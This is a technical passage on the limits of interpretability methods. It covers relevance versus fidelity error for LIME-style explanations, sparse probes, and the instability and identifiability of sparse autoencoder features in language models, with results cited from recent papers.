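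They also define a relevance error. For a yes-or-no decision, this is the fraction of nearby inputs that the black box decides differently from the original, counting only inputs to which the explanation gives the same value as the original. Suppose a bank approves an applicant, and the explanation is an income of at least $65,000 and debt payments of at most 30% of income. A relevance error of 0.02 means that the bank would refuse 2% of the nearby applicants who meet both conditions.

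Koriche and colleagues prove that relevance error cannot be much larger than fidelity error, which they define as a quarter of the average squared difference between the explanation and the black box. In their neighbourhood, each feature independently keeps its original value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), where a larger σ keeps the inputs closer to the original. At least a share (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k) of inputs therefore match the original on all k features, and the explanation gives those inputs the same value. On the inputs that relevance error counts, the explanation equals the black box's original output, so relevance error is the fidelity error averaged over that subset. An average over a subset is at most the overall average divided by the subset's share, so

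relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error

With k = 5 and σ = 1, the multiplier is 4.8. The proof fails if the explanation does not reproduce the original output.

They compared LIME with their own methods on 160 predictions by neural networks, ten from each of 16 data sets. LIME never reproduced the original output exactly, and its average gap ranged from 0.03 to 0.78 across data sets. The table gives results for four of them, using new nearby inputs. "Exact" is the method that searches for the most faithful explanation that meets both requirements:

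| Data set | Fidelity error, exact | Fidelity error, LIME | Relevance error, exact | Relevance error, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| COMPAS | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.137 |
| Nomao | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.024 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 0.038 |

LIME was often more faithful on average, but its relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 data sets and equal on the other. The individual figures are imprecise because results varied a lot between the ten inputs from each data set, but the direction of the difference in relevance error is consistent.

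A low relevance error still does not identify the right features. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has either a high income or large savings, and an applicant has both. An explanation that uses only income has a relevance error of zero, because the bank approves everyone with a high income. The same is true of an explanation that uses only savings. Each explanation gives a sufficient reason for the decision but omits a feature the bank considers. This can happen even when the altered copies vary the two features independently.

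### Sparse probes inside a network

Researchers also fit sparse models to a network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce as it processes an input. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a concept, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from these activations. A k-sparse probe can use only k units. Researchers increase k until accuracy levels off to learn how few units are enough to predict the concept.

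This number may be much smaller than the number of units that represent the concept. Suppose a concept is coded as +1 or −1, and each of 1,000 units equals the concept plus independent noise with a variance of 1. A probe that averages k units is then correct with probability Φ(√k), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function:

| Units used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% |
| 2 | 92.1% |
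| 5 | 98.7% |
| 10 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% |

Accuracy levels off at around ten units, although all 1,000 carry the same information. Any other ten would predict equally well, as in the earlier example with 1,000 predictors. A probe's high accuracy shows that its units contain information about the concept, but not that other units lack it. The probe may also give a large weight to a unit that only cancels noise in the others.

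High accuracy also does not show that the network uses those units. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this on two language models with sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, using features learned by sparse autoencoders rather than the original units. The accuracy of their k-sparse probes generally levelled off at about ten features, and other measures suggested that most features were related to only one concept.

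They then set the feature most correlated with each concept to five times its highest observed activation, and used probes on the model's last layer to measure how much every concept changed. They scored selectivity by dividing the change in the intended concept by the sum of the changes in unrelated ones. Average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the autoencoder and the correlations in its training data. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect, though they are spread over at least seven other categories. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the features that best detect a concept in a model's input are largely different from those that control it in the output.

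## Sparse autoencoders: good reconstruction with the wrong features

The features that Mueller and colleagues manipulated came from sparse autoencoders. Researchers train these because a language model's individual units often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that the model represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. Each activation is then a sum of a few of these directions, and a sparse autoencoder is meant to identify the directions and which of them are present.

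### The objective

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation vector x in two steps:

z = ReLU(Wx + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder computes z, which has one number for each feature (ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero). The decoder multiplies each number by that feature's direction, a column of D, and adds up the results. Training adjusts W, D and the constants b and c to minimise the average over many activations of

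‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

If D were fixed, choosing the best z for one activation would be a Lasso problem with non-negative coefficients. The numbers in x would be the observations and the columns of D would be the predictors, so p would far exceed n. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) describes the encoder as approximating this solution in a single pass.

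The Lasso starts with known predictors, whereas an autoencoder must also learn D. This makes the problem non-convex, so training from different random starting values can produce different features.

The L1 type uses the penalty λ Σ zⱼ. A TopK autoencoder instead keeps the k largest entries of z and does not penalise their size. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of activations, so k is only the average number of entries kept per activation. Researchers usually score these types by the share of variance explained, which is the R² of the reconstruction.

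### Tests with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations by combining about 20 directions at a time from a set of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They gave every autoencoder the correct number of features (3,200) and the correct average number of active features (20). Three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance, but one of these three, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 true features. They counted a true feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some learned feature was above 0.8 (parallel directions have a similarity of 1, and directions at right angles have 0).

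Random features would score nearly as well in this design. If the columns of D were new random directions and the encoder kept the 20 most similar to each activation, a suitably scaled reconstruction would explain about 63% of the variance, because with 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, some are always fairly close to any activation.

The TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the true features, so the data were sufficient to identify them. Korznikov and colleagues think its strict limit on every activation allowed fewer alternative solutions.

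They then made some features much more common than others, as they seem to be in real models, with frequencies from about 1 in 300,000 activations to 1 in 16. All four types explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Missing a rare feature adds little to the average error, so training does little to make the autoencoder learn it.

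### Too few active features

Wrong features can give a better reconstruction than the true ones. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) simulated activations from 50 features, about 11 of them active at a time, and compared two autoencoders limited to five active features. The autoencoder built with the true features had a mean squared error of 4.88. The other, trained in the ordinary way, had an error of 2.73, but the features it learned were mixtures of the true ones.

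Two features are enough to show how this happens. Suppose they are at right angles and each appears with strength 1 in 40% of activations, but the autoencoder only has room for the first. It can still add some of the second direction to its version of the first, while the constant b supplies a fixed amount. The best amount to add is the chance that the second feature is present when the first is, minus the chance when the first is absent:

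| Activations with both features | Second direction added to the first | Error, correct feature | Error, mixed feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 16% (uncorrelated) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 8% | −0.33 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

This is the same omitted-variable bias as in the abortion example, where the treatment's coefficient absorbed part of the effect of a dropped control. If the autoencoder had room for both features, the correct features would give zero error, and mixing them would not reduce it further.

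Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same pattern with five features, two active on average. With a limit of 2 active features, the autoencoder learned all five correctly. With a limit of 1.8, it moved away from the correct features even though it started from them. Four of the learned features each included some of the fifth, which they were correlated with, and the included part had the same sign as the correlation. They prove that when the limit is below the true number of active features, some small change to the correct features always reduces the error.

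Researchers often compare autoencoders by their reconstruction error at a given number of active features. If that number is too low, this comparison would lead them to reject the correct autoencoder. Setting the number too high also produces mixed features, but in the simulations many features were still correct, while setting it too low affected every feature.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the limit at which the learned directions are, on average, closest to perpendicular. This worked in their simulations. In the language model Gemma 2 2B, the limit chosen this way agreed with the one at which sparse probes performed best, and they conclude that most autoencoders in use have too few active features. The method relies on the true directions being nearly perpendicular, which nobody can check directly in a language model.

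### Different features from different starts

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers often train the same autoencoder twice and compare the results. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports this comparison for an autoencoder with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. The two runs differed only in their random starting values, but they shared just 30% of their features.

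To find shared features, Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two runs one-to-one in the way that maximised their average similarity, once using the encoder and once using the decoder. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it still allows an angle of about 45 degrees between the two features.

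Two runs of a smaller autoencoder, with 32,768 features and trained on the model Pythia 160M, had 42% of their features in common. When Paulo and Belrose trained it nine times, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features had clear descriptions that predicted when they would be active, so another run may not find a feature even if it is interpretable.

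The house-price Lasso selected different variables when the homes changed, but here the data stay the same, so sampling error cannot explain the disagreement. The instability theorem for sparse algorithms does not explain it either, because that theorem concerns the effect of deleting an observation.

### L1 and TopK types

Paulo and Belrose found that L1-penalised autoencoders shared more features between runs than TopK ones, even with the same number of active features. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) identify one reason an autoencoder can reconstruct well with the wrong features. Some language models produce a few extremely large activations, so a single direction can account for up to 99.9% of the variance.

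Suppose an activation contains 10 units of this direction. One feature pointing in that direction can rebuild it with an activation of 10. Two features at 60 degrees on either side can also rebuild it, with activations of 10 each, because their sideways parts cancel. The L1 penalty favours the single feature because the total activation is 10 rather than 20. For a TopK autoencoder with enough active features, the loss is the same for both solutions, so different runs can use different combinations.

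Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one harmed the language model's predictions. The table shows what share of the top 50 reappeared in another run:

| Model | Variance in the dominant direction | TopK | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 6.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.9% | 56.0% | 97.0% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96.4% | 10.0% | 98.5% |
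| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% |

Adding an L1 penalty to TopK autoencoders for GPT-2 raised this share from 6.4% to 94.9%. Their reconstruction error and number of active features changed by less than 1%, so neither measure would have revealed the problem. The dominant direction also inflates the usual score, the fraction of variance explained. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside that direction.

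Another remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised sharing between runs to 73–99.5% among the top 50 features. But sharing across all features was still only 44–68%, so most of the disagreement between runs has other causes.

L1 is not always the better choice, because it shrinks the active features, just as the Lasso shrinks its coefficients. In the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, only the TopK autoencoder recovered the true features, but the test did not include an L1 autoencoder.

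### More data

More training data should help if the runs disagree because they have seen too few activations. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by training autoencoders on 5, 25 or 50 million activations and comparing each with one trained on 500 million. For Gemma 2 2B, they found these shares of matching features, using Paulo and Belrose's definition:

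| Training activations | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

With 5 million activations, reconstruction was already close to that of the largest run, and with 25 million it was very close. A researcher who stopped collecting data when reconstruction levelled off would therefore stop long before the features had levelled off.

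These figures may overstate how well independent runs would agree. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe in detail, the feature has the same index number in both autoencoders. That would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random values.

They also prove, under two strong assumptions, that features learned from smaller and larger samples eventually agree. Training must come close to the best possible solution, and all the best solutions must have the same features. When two sets of features reconstruct equally well, as in the example with the dominant direction, more data cannot determine which is right.

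### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose suggest treating the features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. This may be enough for some purposes, such as finding a feature that detects a topic, but it is not enough for the more ambitious goal of listing every feature a model has and then checking, for example, that the model will never lie.

The features that recur across training runs may also matter most. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, compared with 30% for Llama, but the GPT-2 autoencoders were smaller and the matching criterion was looser because it used only the decoder. Most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. Removing randomly chosen stable features harmed reconstruction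 and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

This seems to contradict Delisle and Tan, who found that the most important features were the least reproducible. But only about 1% of features rebuild the dominant direction, so a random sample would contain few of them. Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive relationship between importance and reproducibility across all features.

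Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs lie in roughly the same lower-dimensional part of the activation space, even though their individual directions differ. Combinations of features can therefore agree better across runs than single features do. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tests this on attribution graphs, which show how features influence each other and the model's output. When features were matched one-to-one between two runs, one graph reproduced the other with a score of 0.22, where 1 is perfect. Representing each feature by a sparse combination of the other run's features raised the score to 0.57.

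Researchers usually study only a selected part of such a graph. For that part, the score was 0.85 when the combinations could use all the other run's features, but 0.47 when they could use only those selected in that run. The two runs shared much of the same information, but each selection left out features needed for the other.

### When features are identifiable

Suppose D is known and at most k features are active. Then each activation has a unique z if every set of 2k columns of D is linearly independent. If two different z's gave the same activation, their difference would have at most 2k non-zero entries and D would map it to zero, which linear independence rules out. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) uses a condition of this kind to show when features are recoverable from a trained network.

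A simple encoder can fail to find the answer even when that answer is unique. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, describe two features that point in opposite directions, with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8. The features mostly cancel, so the encoder returns 0.2 and 0. When only one feature is active, the encoder returns the correct strength, and the paper proves that full recovery is possible when the true features are extremely sparse.

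How few features must be active for the irrepresentable condition to hold depends on the number of dimensions. Autoencoders for language models do not necessarily violate it, although Chaudhry and colleagues say they do. With 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions and 40 active features, the condition fails for only about 4% of activations. In the design of Korznikov and colleagues, with 20 of 3,200 features active in 100 dimensions, about 70 inactive features typically violate it, so even a Lasso given the true directions would tend to activate wrong ones. Real features are not random directions, so neither calculation shows whether the condition holds in an actual model.

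*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) gives conditions under which separate runs must nearly agree on both D and z. The conditions are that reconstruction is accurate, features occur in varied combinations, and the columns of D that occur together are sufficiently distinct. The last condition is similar to the restricted-eigenvalue condition for the Lasso. The paper also shows that two autoencoders can have the same D and still activate different features, so comparing directions alone can't establish that two runs agree.

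They made three successive changes to a TopK autoencoder to bring it closer to these conditions. Overlap in the table is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either:

| Version | Error, synthetic | Overlap, synthetic | Error, Pythia 160M | Overlap, Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.11 | 0.166 | 0.40 |
| Negative activations allowed | 0.318 | 0.49 | 0.177 | 0.63 |
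| Penalty on similar directions added | 0.318 | 0.49 | 0.179 | 0.53 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.148 | 0.38 |

The full method was almost perfectly stable on synthetic data with random true directions. On Pythia, it had the lowest error but the least overlap. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution, although the assumption of a few exact linear features may also be wrong for a real model.

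In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) start from that assumption. They prove that if such features exist and occur in sufficiently varied combinations, any smaller set that describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many active features. They also predict that larger autoencoders should keep the common features that smaller ones find.

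Their tests used two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with 4,096 features had a match in every larger one, up to 131,072 features. Autoencoders trained on different data shared 26 to 59% of their features, whereas principal components shared at most 15%. This is good evidence that some features are not accidents of one run. But only about 2,900 features persisted, equal to 2% of those in the largest autoencoder, so they are weak evidence about its many rarer features.

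### New designs

Some new designs borrow the squared penalty of ridge regression and the Elastic net. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on the squared weights of TopK autoencoders for a small language model. The weights of about 90% of features collapsed to zero, but the share of surviving features that recurred across runs rose from under 2% to about 35%. With 40 features active per input, 1,699 of the original 16,384 survived, so the number of recurring features rose only from under 330 to about 600.

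Adding a feature's direction to the model's activations steered its output towards the expected concept in 13.0% of trials, up from 6.3%. But the 13.0% figure excludes the 115 of 300 sampled features for which the researchers could not generate a valid description. If those counted as failures, the success rate would be 8.0%.

Chaudhry and colleagues penalise the activations instead, combining the Elastic net's squared penalty with an L1 penalty weighted separately for each feature, as in the adaptive Lasso. They warn that an ordinary Elastic net shrinks activations more and groups similar features, which can make the features harder to interpret. In simulations with highly correlated directions, TopK left over 95% of its features permanently inactive at typical settings, compared with about 41% for their method. This reduction is useful, but it does not show that the remaining features are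 correct.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoid using an autoencoder to learn a separate set of features by studying language models in which 98 or 99% of the weights are zero. They had another model write a rule for when each remaining weight matters, then tested the rule on new text. The rules passed for about 15% and 10% of non-zero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models therefore still have no reliable description.

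### New tests

Korznikov and colleagues propose comparing every autoencoder with versions whose encoder or decoder keeps its random starting values. On real language models, these baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for making targeted edits to the model's output, while fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72.

One baseline is only partly random because it lets each decoder direction move during training, as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value stays at or above 0.8. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a feature under this constraint can reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any direction, so it can still learn a lot. A completely frozen decoder is a stricter test of whether a score depends on learned directions.

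*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the frozen-decoder test to vectors that summarise satellite data. The trained autoencoders reconstructed the vectors better than every baseline at every level of sparsity, so the learned directions improved reconstruction in this case. Changing the random initialisation altered the share of variance explained by less than 0.01, but runs with equal scores can still learn different features.

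Larger synthetic tests can measure recovery directly. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides artificial data whose features are correlated and hierarchical, as those of language models seem to be. In its tests, an autoencoder with a more powerful encoder, which picks features one at a time, reconstructed the data better without learning the true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data to test autoencoder benchmarks. It includes a perfect autoencoder with the true features and activations, and deliberately damaged ones with random weights or shuffled directions. A benchmark that fails to rank the perfect autoencoder above the damaged ones cannot show that a real autoencoder has found the right features.
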